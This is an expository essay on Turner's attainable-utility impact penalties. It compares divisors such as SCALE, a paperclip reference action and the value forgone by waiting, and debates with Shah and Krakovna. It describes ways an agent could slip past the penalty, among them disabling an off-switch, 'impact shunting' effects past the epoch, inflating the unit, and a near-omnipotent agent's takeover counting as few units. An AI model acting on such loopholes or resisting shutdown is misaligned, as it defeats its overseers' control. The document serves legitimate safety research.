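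With an own-reward penalty, the relevant constant is the one in the task reward. A λ of 8.5 was enough to keep the workshop robot out of the storeroom. If the designer gives the robot 9 extra points per step whatever it does, its attainable value becomes 100 without the machines and 120 with them. The ratio falls from 2 to 0.2 while the advantage of fetching the machines is still 17, so the sufficient λ rises to 85.

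In their appendix, Turner and colleagues claim full protection against added constants only for a unit that is itself a change in attainable value, such as the effect of a small reference action.

### A more powerful agent pays less

A designer could work around the arbitrary zero point by consistently using one convention, such as rewards between 0 and 1. That doesn't address Turner's own 2020 objection that SCALE grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty for a given gain shrinks.

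He thinks the last gains in power are the dangerous ones. On a scale where 1 is the most power an agent could attain, he suggests it might go from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking simple security precautions, whereas going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. Dividing each gain by its starting value gives 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for the first and 0.09 ÷ 0.9 = 0.1 for the second, so the penalty is eight times as large for the gain that worries him less.

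The following calculation, which isn't Turner's, shows how large λ would have to be to make up for this. Assume an own-reward penalty, a discount factor close to 1, and an opportunity that disappears if the agent waits, like the storeroom that is about to lock. The agent can attain V if it does nothing and kV if it takes the opportunity, where k is greater than 1.

The change in power is kV − V, and the unit is V, so the agent pays

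λ × (kV − V) ÷ V = λ(k − 1)

It pays this once, because on the next step both acting and waiting start from the new position. In return, it can collect about kV − V = (k − 1)V more task reward than before, if the reward it misses during the step itself is negligible. The gain is unattractive when λ(k − 1) is at least (k − 1)V, or

λ ≥ V (approximately)

The factor k cancels, so the same λ deters both a doubling of power and a thousandfold increase. How much the agent could already attain determines λ. For the workshop robot, V is 10, so the rule gives a λ of 10. The exact figure is 8.5, because at a discount factor of 0.9 the step spent fetching the machines reduces the benefit from 20 to 17.

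The rule also explains why the robot's threshold rose from 8.5 to 850 when faster machines raised V from 10 to 1,000. An agent whose coefficient had become too small in this way would show no sign of it until a suitable opportunity arose.

This could not have shown up in the grid worlds. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 however capable the agent is, so no gain in power could be worth more than 1 to it.

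The penalty is weaker if the opportunity doesn't disappear. When the storeroom stays open, the measured gain falls from 20 to 3 and the unit rises from 10 to 27, so the ratio of gain to unit is 1/9 instead of 2. Fetching the machines still beats staying at the bench by 17, so the designer would need a λ of 153 to deter it. Comparing longer periods of waiting, as the planning agents did, would prevent most of this weakening, but the rule λ ≥ V would still apply.

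A limit on attainable value would limit how large λ needs to be. If the task reward is between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.996, V can never exceed 250, so a λ of 250 is enough for every opportunity of the disappearing kind, however capable the agent becomes. But while the agent is still weak, a λ this large would make it refuse almost any improvement to its tools. At V = 10, a tool that raised its attainable value from 10 to 11 would gain it 1 point and incur a penalty of 25. The agent could still work with the tools it had, because an own-reward penalty does not apply to that.

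The limit also depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a maximum of 10, and one of 0.9999 gives 10,000. A robot that earns a point for every paperclip, with no cap on how many it can make in a step, has no maximum.

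## Dividing by the effect of a small reference action

SCALE is a level of attainable value, so it depends on where the designer puts zero. Turner's first proposal, from 2018, avoided this problem by dividing one change in attainable value by another. The unit is the change that a small, harmless action would cause, and his example is making one paperclip.

### One paperclip and a budget of N

In this version, each goal is a utility function that scores a whole history of actions and observations between 0 and 1, and an agent that is shut down can attain only 0. The task is represented by one such function. To measure power, Turner considers every goal that a computer program could express and gives simpler goals more weight. A real system would have to use a small selection of these goals.

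The designer builds a device that, on receiving a signal, uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. At every time step the agent estimates how much sending the signal would change its attainable utility, averaged over all the goals, compared with doing nothing. It doesn't have to send the signal. The estimated change is the unit. The designer also chooses a whole number N, the budget, and the agent scores each plan as

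task utility − (total change in attainable utility) ÷ (N × unit)

The coefficient λ is therefore 1/N. If making a paperclip would change average attainable utility by 0.001, and N is 100, an action that changes that average by 0.02 counts as 20 units and incurs a penalty of 0.2 in utility.

The agent's past penalties also have to count. Turner imagines a button that carries a penalty of 0.1 per press and yields 0.5 utility if it works. An agent that considered only future penalties would keep pressing after every failure, because each new press would look worthwhile by itself. Turner therefore adds past penalties to the penalty for any plan that involves acting, but not to the penalty for doing nothing. After five failures, a sixth press would bring the total penalty to 0.6, which is more than the utility the button could yield. The total resets to zero at the end of each epoch, a long period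 that Turner suggests might last 100 years.

### Keeping the unit small

Dividing by too large a unit makes the penalty for every other action too small, so most of Turner's safeguards lower the unit. He only needs it to be no greater than the effect of making a paperclip.

One danger is that making a paperclip might sometimes have large consequences. Turner suggests having the agent estimate the effects of 50 similar actions and use the smallest non-zero effect as the unit. If 49 of them would change attainable utility by 0.001 and one would change it by 0.5, the average is about 0.011, but the minimum is 0.001. He also suggests keeping the smallest non-zero unit the agent has ever calculated, so the unit can fall over time but never rise.

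The agent might also deliberately inflate the unit by increasing the effect of making the next paperclip. To prevent this, Turner applies a penalty of 1.01 to any action the agent expects to raise the unit. Task utility never exceeds 1, so no gain could offset the penalty. Read literally, though, this rule could forbid a lot of ordinary work, because using energy makes the remaining energy scarcer, which could slightly increase the effect of making the next paperclip. The running minimum makes the rule largely unnecessary, because it prevents the unit from rising.

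If the unit is zero, the formula divides by zero, so Turner applies the same penalty of 1.01 to every action except the no-op. This rule also covers an agent that is certain people will shut it down before the epoch ends, whatever it does. Such an agent calculates a long-term attainable utility of zero whether it acts or waits, so even a drastic action would appear to have no long-term effect. Making a paperclip would also appear to have none, so the unit is zero and the rule keeps the agent inactive. Turner suggests that the agent should signal when this happens, so that its operators can take it offline.

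These safeguards are more likely to make an agent too cautious than too bold. One mistaken estimate of 0.000001 among the 50 would make every penalty 1,000 times as large, and the running minimum would preserve the mistake. A false alarm could do the same. If the agent briefly became 99.9% sure that it was about to be shut down, the effect of making a paperclip on its attainable utility would fall to about a thousandth of its usual size, and the unit would stay at that level after the alarm had passed.

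### Why the budget is a ceiling

Turner proves that the agent never chooses an action with a scaled penalty greater than 1. The scaled penalty is the change the action causes divided by N × unit.

Any plan that begins with such an action has a task utility of at most 1. Its later actions can't reduce the penalty, because each adds an absolute value, which is never negative. The plan's total score is therefore less than 1 − 1 = 0. Doing nothing has no penalty and a task utility of at least 0, so it scores higher, and the agent chooses it.

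The same reasoning limits the sum of all the penalties in a plan, including those already incurred in the epoch. Each unit of penalty subtracts 1/N from the agent's reward, which is at most 1 before penalties, so a plan with more than N units is worse for the agent than doing nothing. If doing nothing would yield a reward of 0.6, a plan can add at most 0.4, and the limit falls to 0.4N. The N-unit limit is a special case of Overman and Bayati's bound, λ ≥ B ÷ κ, with the largest advantage B equal to 1. A λ of 1/N is then large enough whenever every harmful plan counts as at least N units, apart from possible ties.

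The formula still trades reward against power at a constant rate. Without a limit on reward, a plan with enough reward could outweigh the penalty for any number of units. Limiting reward puts a ceiling on how much power a plan can gain and still be better than doing nothing, but below that ceiling the agent weighs reward against power as before. The ceiling therefore doesn't make the agent choose useful plans that no coefficient selects. In the earlier example, the catastrophe had a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, and the useful plan had a reward of 0.3 and a penalty of 4. A budget of 9 excludes the catastrophe, but the useful plan is better than doing nothing only if the budget is above 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13.3.

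The bound must apply to total utility over the whole epoch. If a designer instead limits the reward to 1 per step, the total can reach 250 with the grid worlds' discount factor of 0.996, and the ceiling rises to 250N units. Bounding the total also has drawbacks, which depend on how the task reward grows with the agent's capabilities.

The ceiling can also be too high to exclude any action. Attainable utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no single action can change their average by more than 1. If N × unit is 1 or more, even a catastrophic action has a scaled penalty of at most 1. With a unit of 0.001, a budget of 1,000 is enough to remove the protection against single actions.

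The proof also assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate. An agent with a poor model of the world could cause a large change it didn't predict, although Turner thinks this unlikely if its designers keep it away from powerful equipment at first. The ceiling also doesn't cover effects that the agent delays until the epoch is over, a tactic Turner calls "impact shunting". And the proof doesn't establish that N units of power are harmless. Turner expects that preventing shutdown would nearly always far exceed a conservative budget, but this is a conjecture about real environments.

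Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a newer design that also depends on a bounded task reward. It combines this reward with an extension of Turner's penalty and three other aims: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, and being truthful. The design ranks these aims by setting strict gaps between their weights, so a gain in a lower-ranked aim can't make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one. Turner's agent, by contrast, can exchange task utility for power until it has used up its budget.

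### Rescaling and added constants

Using a reference action solves SCALE's problem of an arbitrary zero point. Suppose an agent can attain a value of 10 after a no-op, 10.1 after a mild reference action, and 12 after a larger action. The larger action changes attainable value by 2 and the mild one by 0.1, so the larger action counts as 20 units. The table shows the effect of adding 90 to every attainable value or multiplying them all by 100.

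| | No-op | Mild action | Larger action | Change ÷ no-op value | Change ÷ mild action's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 10 | 10.1 | 12 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 90 added | 100 | 100.1 | 102 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,200 | 0.2 | 20 |

Turner and colleagues prove the general result in Proposition 1 of their appendix. Replacing every auxiliary reward R with cR + b, where c is positive and b is any constant, changes every attainable value Q to cQ + b ÷ (1 − γ). Subtracting the value of the no-op removes the term with b, and dividing by another such difference removes c, so the penalized reward stays the same. In his thesis, Turner repeats the proposition under the name "equivariance", since the raw penalty is multiplied by c and only the ratio stays fixed.

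A reader of a later account pointed out that adding a constant changes a penalty divided by SCALE. Turner agreed and suggested dividing by the effect of a mild action instead. For near-term systems, he left the choice to the designer.

The designer can add a different constant to each auxiliary reward, because each constant cancels separately. The multiplier has to be the same for all the rewards, as with SCALE.

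The added constant must also continue after shutdown. If the agent in the table shuts itself down, its attainable value falls from 10 to 0, a change of 100 units. If the designer adds 9 points per step, but only while the agent is running, the value falls from 100 to 0, a change of 1,000 units. Turner's 2018 version excludes this kind of shift by fixing the utility after shutdown at zero.

This protection doesn't extend to the task reward. If a designer multiplies the task reward by c, they must still multiply λ by c, as the same proposition states. Here, that means dividing N by c.

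### When the agent becomes more capable

Turner considers an agent that suddenly gains a solar system's worth of matter arranged for computing. Because the agent keeps recalculating the unit, he expects the penalties, and hence the budget, to stay about the same. The agent might make several times as many paperclips, but only by using the same budget more efficiently.

This is plausible if capability changes the effects of the reference action and of other actions in the same proportion. For an agent with vast resources, the energy for a paperclip and the energy for a factory are both smaller fractions of the total, so a factory that used to count as a million paperclips still does. With SCALE as the unit, the penalty for taking the factory would shrink as the agent's total attainable value grew.

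The proportion could easily change, though. In Turner's example, a rise in power from 0.5 to 0.9 is probably benign, and a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is more worrying. With a constant unit of 0.01, the first gain counts as 40 units and the second as 9, so a budget of 20 would forbid the less worrying gain and allow the more worrying one. The second gain would count for more only if the unit shrank by a factor of more than 4.4 as the agent's power rose. The unit might shrink that much, since making a paperclip should have less effect on the power of an agent that already controls nearly everything, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

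Turner's most extreme case is an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. It could reverse anything it did, so making a paperclip would leave all its attainable utilities unchanged. The unit would be zero and the agent would do nothing. Turner calls this result trivial and unrepresentative, and it holds only if the unit is exactly zero. For an agent with almost perfect control, making a paperclip might change average attainable utility by 10^−9 and taking over a country by 10^−8. The takeover would count as only ten units, well within a budget of 100.

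The reference action may also change in ways that have nothing to do with power. If the agent learns to make paperclips with a tenth of the energy, the unit might fall from 0.001 to 0.0001. An action that changes attainable utility by 0.02 then counts as 200 units instead of 20, so an agent with a budget of 100 can no longer take it. If making a paperclip becomes more consequential instead, the running minimum keeps the unit at its old value. But the minimum doesn't help if the reference action was already consequential when the agent first estimated its effect, because there is no smaller earlier value to keep.

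The running minimum matters a lot when the task reward has no upper bound, as the workshop robot example shows. The robot measures power by its own attainable value, which is 10 at the bench and 30 with the extra machines. Suppose the reference action is oiling its machine, which would raise the attainable value from 10 to 10.1.

| | Value after no-op | Unit | Units gained by fetching | Advantage of fetching | Sufficient λ |
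|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 10 | 0.1 | 200 | 17 | 0.085 |
| 100 times faster, unit recalculated | 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 1,700 | 8.5 |
| 100 times faster, running minimum | 1,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 1,700 | 0.085 |

If the robot recalculates the unit, the sufficient coefficient rises by a factor of 100, as it did with SCALE. The running minimum prevents this by keeping the unit at its original size, but it helps only while the reference action is becoming more consequential. If fetching the machines became more rewarding without changing either effect on attainable value, the designer would still need a larger λ.

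### The scales in the early examples

Turner first illustrated the method with a few tiny worlds, using a budget of 1 and a unit of 0.5. In one, the agent's task is to have paint on the floor, and it measures power by four equally weighted goals: paint on the floor, no paint on the floor, being in a closet, and being outside it. Knocking over a paint bucket makes one goal unattainable, a change of 0.25, which gives a scaled penalty of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The agent therefore earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and spills the paint. Entering the closet through its one-way door would make two goals unattainable, for a scaled penalty of 1, and earn no reward, so the total would be −1.

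In another case, the agent thinks it 95% likely that a person will switch it off. Disabling the switch would raise its attainable utility for each of three goals from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases. That is an average change of 0.95 per goal, so the scaled penalty is 1.9, and the agent leaves the switch alone.

One reader praised these examples but objected that the utility functions were all alike in complexity and had "convenient scales relative to ImpactUnit", Turner's name for the unit. The reader asked how far the scales could change before the agents behaved badly. Turner's reply didn't address this, but his numbers allow a rough answer. The agent spills the paint only if N × unit is above 0.25, and the proof rules out disabling the switch only if N × unit is below 0.95. Both examples therefore work within a range of slightly less than a factor of four.

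A unit of 0.5 is also far larger than the effect of making a paperclip, because an action of that size would remove half of the attainable utility in the paint world. If making a paperclip changed attainable utility by 0.000001 and that were the unit, a budget of 1 would forbid almost everything. The designer would need a budget between 250,000 and 950,000 to get the same behavior. Turner would look for the right budget, N, by starting low and raising it gradually.

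The reader also objected that the paperclip unit standardizes the penalty but not the reward. A task with tiny rewards would leave the agent idle, while an agent that saw a way to make an astronomical number of paperclips would presumably go ahead. Turner answered that task utility also lies between 0 and 1. This solves the problem of astronomical rewards, but not of tiny ones. If the utility function gives a full score only for a trillion paperclips and rises in proportion, making a thousand scores 10^−9, and the agent can't justify even one unit of impact unless N is greater than a billion.

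A related worry was that an agent might collect no money if the penalty was slightly too high, and as much as it could if the penalty was slightly too low. Turner replied that a bounded utility must eventually bring diminishing returns, and that the agent would never exceed N units anyway. Both points are correct, but the agent may still jump from doing nothing to using all N units. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the agent can do with N units.

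The reader's other example was a car that leaves a narrow tunnel and reaches an intersection. A penalty suited to the few options in the tunnel might stop the car at the intersection, where it has many more. Turner thought an agent asked to drive someone would avoid the problem by building a self-driving car that it could activate with a single action, provided the agent predicted that activating the car would have little impact. That answer shifts the problem from many small penalties to whether the measure counts everything the car does once activated.

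### Choosing a reference action

A good reference action must be harmless and have a small but nonzero effect. Making a paperclip is the workshop robot's ordinary work, but its measured effect is zero because the robot's attainable value is 10 whether or not it makes a clip. Using it as the reference action would make the unit zero, and the zero-unit rule would then stop all the robot's work. Turner's device avoids this problem because it uses energy that the agent could have spent on other goals. With an own-reward penalty, the designer needs an action that slightly changes the agent's future ability to do its task, such as oiling the machine.

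The agent must also be able to estimate the effect accurately, which is harder for a small difference than for a large total. In the table of rescaled values, the larger action incurs a penalty of 0.2 whether the designer divides by SCALE with a λ of 1 or by the effect of the mild action with a λ of 0.01. Suppose the designer wants this penalty to be correct to within 0.1. An inequality in Turner and colleagues' proof that the penalized reward converges during learning gives the allowable error in the agent's estimates of the change and the unit. Each estimate can be off by about 0.77 with SCALE, but by only about 0.03 with the mild action. Their grid-world experiments used SCALE, so they don't show whether a learning agent could estimate a reference unit well enough.

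The length of a time step also affects the total penalty. Suppose one action raises attainable value by 2 and the next lowers it by 2. An agent that treats the pair as a single action may measure no change, but one that treats them separately measures a total change of 4, or 40 units when the unit is 0.1. Turner shows that dividing actions more finely can only increase the total penalty, while the reference action remains a single action. A budget chosen for an agent that plans in hours could therefore be much too small for one that plans in seconds.

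Another reader objected that people might accept the reference action as routine but become slightly more likely to shut the agent down after anything else it did. Turner calculates the unit from the immediate effect of making a paperclip, to isolate the energy it uses, whereas the penalty for other actions also includes any long-term change in the chance of shutdown. If the unit is 0.000001 and an action raises that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, attainable utility can change by as much as 0.001, which is 1,000 units. Turner partly welcomed this effect, since it would discourage the agent from doing things people might disapprove of, but he also listed it among the proposal's possible flaws. The reader questioned whether the agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action would satisfy all but one of the criteria Turner had set for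 a good impact measure.

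## Dividing by what the agent forgoes by doing nothing

In 2020 Turner proposed a third unit, meant for agents more capable than people. It is the value the agent gives up if it waits for one step instead of taking its best action:

unit = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, ∅)

When the workshop's storeroom is about to lock, the robot's best action is to fetch the two machines, which is worth 27. Doing nothing is worth 9, so the unit is 18. Like the effect of making a paperclip, this unit is a difference between two attainable values, so any constant the designer adds to every step's reward cancels out. Unlike making a paperclip, which was chosen to be trivial, the action that sets this unit is the most valuable one the agent has.

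### From equation 2 to equation 5

Turner reached this unit through a series of changes to the original formula, and he numbered the results. Equation 1 is the original penalty with a single auxiliary reward. Equation 2 puts the task reward in its place, so the agent pays

λ × |Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(s, ∅)| ÷ Q∗(s, ∅)

This closes the loophole of the device that holds auxiliary values constant.

Equation 3 ignores immediate reward, because equation 2 makes the robot pay for every ordinary paperclip. Write V∗(after a) for the expected attainable value of the state that follows action a. The penalty becomes

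λ × |V∗(after a) − V∗(after ∅)| ÷ Q∗(s, ∅)

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to maximize its reward one step at a time. The agent receives no penalty for a harmful act that brings immediate reward and doesn't change how much value the agent can attain later.

Equation 4 keeps the top of the fraction and replaces the bottom with V∗(s) − Q∗(s, ∅). Equation 5 then counts only increases:

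λ × max(V∗(after a) − V∗(after ∅), 0) ÷ (V∗(s) − Q∗(s, ∅))

Without this last change, a cautious agent would incur a penalty for passing up its best plan or using up a one-time opportunity.

The table applies each formula to the workshop robot. It includes a rush job, in which the robot runs its machine so hard that it makes four clips now but only half a clip per step afterwards, which lowers the robot's attainable value from 10 to 5.

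| Penalty, as a multiple of λ | Make a clip | Rush job | Fetch the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 2 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| Equation 3 | 0 | 0.56 | 2.22 |
| Equation 4 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Equation 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |

(Equation 3 divides by 9, the value of waiting. Earlier calculations for this robot divided by 10, its attainable value one step later, which makes little difference.)

If doing nothing is already the best action, the unit is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing. He considers the choice of no-op the only arbitrary one left, and he doesn't think it requires much care. He thinks a randomly selected action would work as the baseline, unless it systematically helped the agent gain attainable value.

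Turner wanted the new unit because SCALE penalizes the last gains in power least, even though they may take the most resources. He also argues that confining a superintelligent agent to a box would barely reduce what it could attain. Almost nothing short of being switched off would change such an agent's attainable value by a large fraction, so the designer needs a unit that makes the penalty sensitive to small changes.

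SCALE penalized the gain from 0.9 to 0.99 an eighth as much as the gain from 0.5 to 0.9. Under equation 5, the penalty for each is about λ if that gain is the best thing the agent can do at the time. The new unit therefore makes the two penalties about equal, but Turner's argument suggests that the gain from 0.9 to 0.99 should be penalized more.

### The best action costs about λ, whatever its size

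The equality is exact in a simple case, and the following derivation isn't Turner's. Suppose that neither the best action nor the no-op pays any immediate reward. Let A be the attainable value after the best action and B the attainable value after waiting. Then V∗(s) is γA and Q∗(s, ∅) is γB, so the unit is γ(A − B). The change in power is A − B. The agent therefore pays

λ × (A − B) ÷ γ(A − B) = λ ÷ γ

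Because A − B cancels, the agent's penalty is λ ÷ γ whether the best action adds 0.01 or 1,000 to future value. For the workshop robot, which has a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this gives the 1.11λ in the table. With γ = 0.996, the penalty is almost exactly λ.

An action that isn't the best is penalized by a fraction of this amount, equal to its gain divided by the largest gain. Immediate reward lowers the penalty further. Suppose a customer gives the robot 18 points when it takes the machines. The robot's future attainable value still rises by 20, but the reward doubles the unit from 18 to 36, which halves the penalty to 0.56λ.

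This unit works well at keeping the penalty from shrinking when the agent could act later instead. When the storeroom door stays open, the measured gain from fetching shrinks, so a designer who divides by attainable value needs a λ of 153. With the new unit, the value forgone by waiting falls from 18 to 2.7, in step with the measured gain, and the penalty stays at 1.11λ. A λ of 15.3 keeps the robot out whether or not the door is about to lock. The new unit also preserves the penalty for disabling an off-switch that the agent could disable now or a moment later, where the original penalty nearly vanishes.

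But the designer has to know how large the temptation is. The next table gives the λ at which fetching all the machines from a storeroom that is about to lock is no better than staying at the bench, for different numbers of machines.

| Machines in the storeroom | Advantage of fetching them | Sufficient λ, dividing by attainable value | Sufficient λ, dividing by the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
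| 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 17 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| 999 | 8,990 | 9.0 | 8,091 |

With this divisor, λ has to match the size of the agent's gain, whereas with SCALE it had to match what the agent could already attain, and the penalty grew in proportion to the gain. At a λ of 10, an agent that turns down one machine would accept 999, because the penalty is still only 11.1.

A huge opportunity also shrinks the penalty for taking a modest one. If the storeroom holds one machine and the robot takes it, the penalty is 1.11λ. If the storeroom holds 999 machines and the robot takes only one, the unit is 8,991 and the penalty is about 0.001λ. The robot takes one machine in both cases, so a designer who watched the penalties would learn little about how much power it had gained.

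The implications for preventing a catastrophe depend on whether attainable value has a limit. If it can't exceed 250, as with a capped reward and the grid worlds' discount factor, a λ of 250 is again enough to deter any gain. It also deters nearly everything that requires preparation. The penalty for sharpening a tool is about 250 whenever sharpening is the agent's best option, and the agent could never get more than 250 in reward. At the same λ, SCALE's penalty for a 10% improvement was only a tenth as large.

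If attainable value has no limit, then for any fixed λ the designer picks, the agent will accept the penalty once the gain is large enough. The penalty therefore fails to deter the largest gains.

The flat penalty is also hard to reconcile with Turner's plan for using equation 5. He wants catastrophic plans to incur a penalty at least, say, ten times that of the most impactful reasonable plan. An action that gives at least as much immediate reward as waiting incurs a penalty of at most λ ÷ γ, and useful preparation already incurs that much when it is the agent's best option. In that case, a catastrophic plan can incur ten times the penalty only by taking about ten times as many penalized steps.

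### The off-switch experiment

Turner reports one test of equation 5, in the grid world with the off-switch. The agent that compared single steps disabled the switch at any λ up to 1 under the original formula, but only at a λ of 0.125 or less under equation 5.

Turner notes that the agent is no longer penalized for finishing the level, because equation 5 ignores decreases. The penalty comes from following the most rewarding route beforehand.

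The agent earns no reward along the best route until it arrives, when it receives 1, so each step incurs a penalty of about λ. This roughly explains the limit of 0.125, which corresponds to about eight penalized steps. One of those steps disables the switch, which raises attainable value from 0 to nearly 1 if waiting at that point would mean shutdown. An ordinary step towards the goal raises it by only about 0.004, at a discount factor of 0.996, but the penalty is about λ for both.

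So the experiment is weak evidence that equation 5 singles out resistance to shutdown. By this arithmetic, an agent with an equally long walk and no off-switch would also stay put at any λ above roughly 0.125. The level can't show whether the penalty targets resistance in particular because, as Turner and colleagues observe, the agent can't reach the goal there without interfering with the switch. The best possible outcome is that the agent does nothing useful, so an agent that never did anything useful anywhere would get full marks.

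Turner and colleagues' bigger experiments, in worlds based on the Game of Life, used a random auxiliary reward, so they didn't test the own-reward version. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher who had designed an earlier impact measure, objected that the results were unlikely to carry over to that version. Turner replied that he had kept the two versions separate, and that he expected the own-reward version to do badly in those worlds, where gaining power over other agents isn't the problem. He conceded that the own-reward version hadn't been thoroughly validated.

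### Doing nothing or taking everything

Krakovna's main objection was that an own-reward penalty works against the task reward, because the agent earns points for R and loses points for becoming able to earn R. She expected such an agent either to do nothing or to maximize its reward, depending on λ. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, who had worked through the algebra in a comment on Turner's proposal.

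The problem is easiest to see when the penalty has no unit and is simply λ times the raw increase in the agent's attainable value. In the example of the storeroom that is about to lock, fetching one machine has an advantage of 8 and raises attainable value by 10, so it is worthwhile when λ is below 0.80. Fetching two machines has an advantage of 17 and raises attainable value by 20, so the limit is 0.85. For 999 machines, the figures are 8,990 and 9,990, and the limit is 0.90. Every gain becomes worthwhile at nearly the same λ, because the benefit of a gain in attainable value is that same gain one step later, discounted by γ, which is 0.9 here. The limits would all be exactly γ if the robot didn't miss making a clip while it fetched.

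The small differences run the wrong way, too. A designer who lowered λ gradually would see no fetching at all until 0.90, when the robot would become willing to take 999 machines. It would never choose to take just one while it could take them all, which makes this another case of a linear penalty skipping the moderate plan. (If the door stayed open, the limits would be 4, 5.7 and 9.0, in the same order.)

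Dividing by what the robot forgoes by doing nothing doesn't change this order. In any one situation, this unit is the same for every action, so dividing by it has the same effect as choosing a smaller λ. With 999 machines on offer, the robot becomes willing to take them all once λ falls below 8,091, while fetching only one would be worthwhile only below 7,193.

Shah's algebra gives the general version. He assumes that the world is deterministic, that doing nothing leaves it exactly as it was, and that rewards belong to states, so the agent receives R(s) for being in s whatever it does there. With no unit, and as long as the agent never does anything worse than waiting, its penalized reward at step t is

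R(sₜ) − λ × (V∗(sₜ₊₁) − V∗(sₜ))

Each V∗ appears twice in the total. The agent loses λV∗(s) on the step that takes it into s, and gets λV∗(s) back on the step after, when the amount counts for slightly less because of discounting. Only the difference is left. Apart from a constant set by the starting state, the agent behaves as if it received

R(s) − k × V∗(s), where k = λ(1 − γ) ÷ γ

In Shah's reading, the agent is penalized for reaching good states in proportion to how good they are. Suppose it stays forever in a state that gives a reward of r per step. V∗ is then r ÷ (1 − γ), and the agent's reward minus the penalty is r × (1 − λ ÷ γ) per step. Whatever the size of r, this is positive when λ is below γ and negative when λ is above it.

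Shah also analyzed equation 5 itself. In his setting the agent receives a penalty of λ ÷ γ at every step of its best plan, for as long as the plan lasts. The agent discounts penalties just as it discounts rewards, so even if the plan never ends, the penalties add up to a finite total, λ ÷ (γ(1 − γ)). The agent will therefore follow its best plan if the plan earns enough more than doing nothing. Shah added up the penalties without discounting them and got an infinite total, so his conclusion that the agent could never commit to its best plan, whatever the task, was too strong. But the penalty is the same whether or not the plan gains power, which is what Shah found strange.

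His setting and the table, in which the robot makes clips without penalty, give different results only because the designer credits the point to a different step. The workshop robot earns its point for the act of making a clip. Suppose the designer instead awards the point for being in a state where a clip has just been made. Making a clip then leads to a state worth 10 instead of 9, which counts as a gain in power under equation 5, and the robot is penalized 1.11λ for each clip. It stops work at any λ above 0.81.

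### The factory manager

Shah also explained the difficulty in words. Optimizing for something means acting over a period so that there is more of it, and becoming more able to optimize for it means acting now so that there can be more of it later. The two differ only in actions taken for immediate reward. He said the closest he could get to "optimize, without becoming more able to optimize" was telling the agent to be short-sighted, which would make it useless.

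Turner replied with an example. A factory owner could tell Shah to make a lot of paperclips this month, and warn him that he would lose his job if he increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. Shah could follow that instruction without being short-sighted, since he could still foresee problems and prevent them. Turner also asked him to compare three plans:

- make ten paperclips a day
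- make ten a day, but also take over the planet and control a conglomerate that could make millions, and never does
- take over the planet and make millions a day

The second plan gives the agent more power than the first but collects no more paperclips, which shows that power and reward differ. An own-reward penalty would be larger for the second plan, so the agent would prefer the first at any λ above zero. But even without a penalty, a maximizer has little reason to choose the second plan. The dangerous choice is between the first and third plans, where the all-or-nothing problem returns.

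Shah answered that the instruction made sense to him only because he already understood "production capacity" and "upgrading machines", and he was still unsure what it allowed. He asked whether he could repair a broken machine, buy a new factory, make people work longer hours, spread propaganda so that others gave him paperclips, or find a steel supplier that reduced the defect rate. He also asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it.

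Under Equation 5, any λ high enough to keep the workshop robot away from two spare machines also stops it from repairing its only machine. Suppose that machine breaks and takes one step to fix. The robot's attainable value is 10 after fixing it and 9 after waiting, because it could still fix the machine on the next step. Fixing it is the best action available and earns no immediate reward, so the penalty is 1.11λ. A working machine is worth 9 to the robot, so it won't make the repair at any λ above 8.1, but preventing the upgrade takes a λ of 15.3. Dividing by attainable value would have worked better, because at the λ of 8.5 that protected the storeroom, the penalty for the repair would have been less than one point.

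Turner told Shah that these were good questions and that he still thought the idea had some merit. Another reader later made a similar point, that a robot rewarded with points for paperclips may have nothing useful to do in the next moment except move its arm towards the wire, which earns no points. Turner replied that an agent can accept unrewarded steps for the sake of later reward, but he agreed that equation 5 penalizes the agent for moving towards its objective, which was one reason he was dissatisfied with it. He compared the behavior he wanted to starting 1,050 feet up in a landscape and being allowed to walk anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. The agent would use roughly the resources it had and be penalized heavily for gaining more. His equations didn't fully capture this, and he doubted that any simple equation would.

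Designers who try to get around the problem by rewarding useful steps as they happen, such as the arm's movement, can switch the penalty off. These rewards act as hints, and better hints put more of an action's long-term worth into its immediate reward, which the penalty has ignored since equation 3. With perfect hints, of the kind that leave the best unpenalized plan unchanged, the remaining attainable value is the same in every state. Fetching the 999 machines then counts as no gain in power, and no λ deters it. Imperfect hints would still reduce the penalty on power gains, along with the penalty on the useful preparation they were meant to encourage.

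When Turner finished the 2020 series, he gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, it was better to penalize gains in the agent's own attainable value than gains in its ability to pursue other goals. About a year later, he thought penalizing gains in the agent's own attainable value was worse than penalizing the average gain over many goals, though he still thought there might be a good way to do it.

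### Satisficing, quantilization and a strawberry

Shah thought auxiliary rewards were a better proxy for power than the agent's own reward, for a reason unrelated to λ. An agent pursuing its own task isn't following the best plan for the auxiliary goals, so its prospects for those goals change as it acts, and the changes track what people ordinarily call power. But an agent that predicts perfectly and follows the best plan for its own reward never ends up better placed than it expected, so a penalty based on that reward can only measure the gap between the agent's plan and a deliberately worse alternative, such as waiting for a step. Turner answered that he meant power as the kind of opportunity an actor of roughly human ability could notice and exploit, so gaining a lot of money would count even if the agent had foreseen it. Shah replied that this, like "be nice", was an intuition that still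 had to be formalized.

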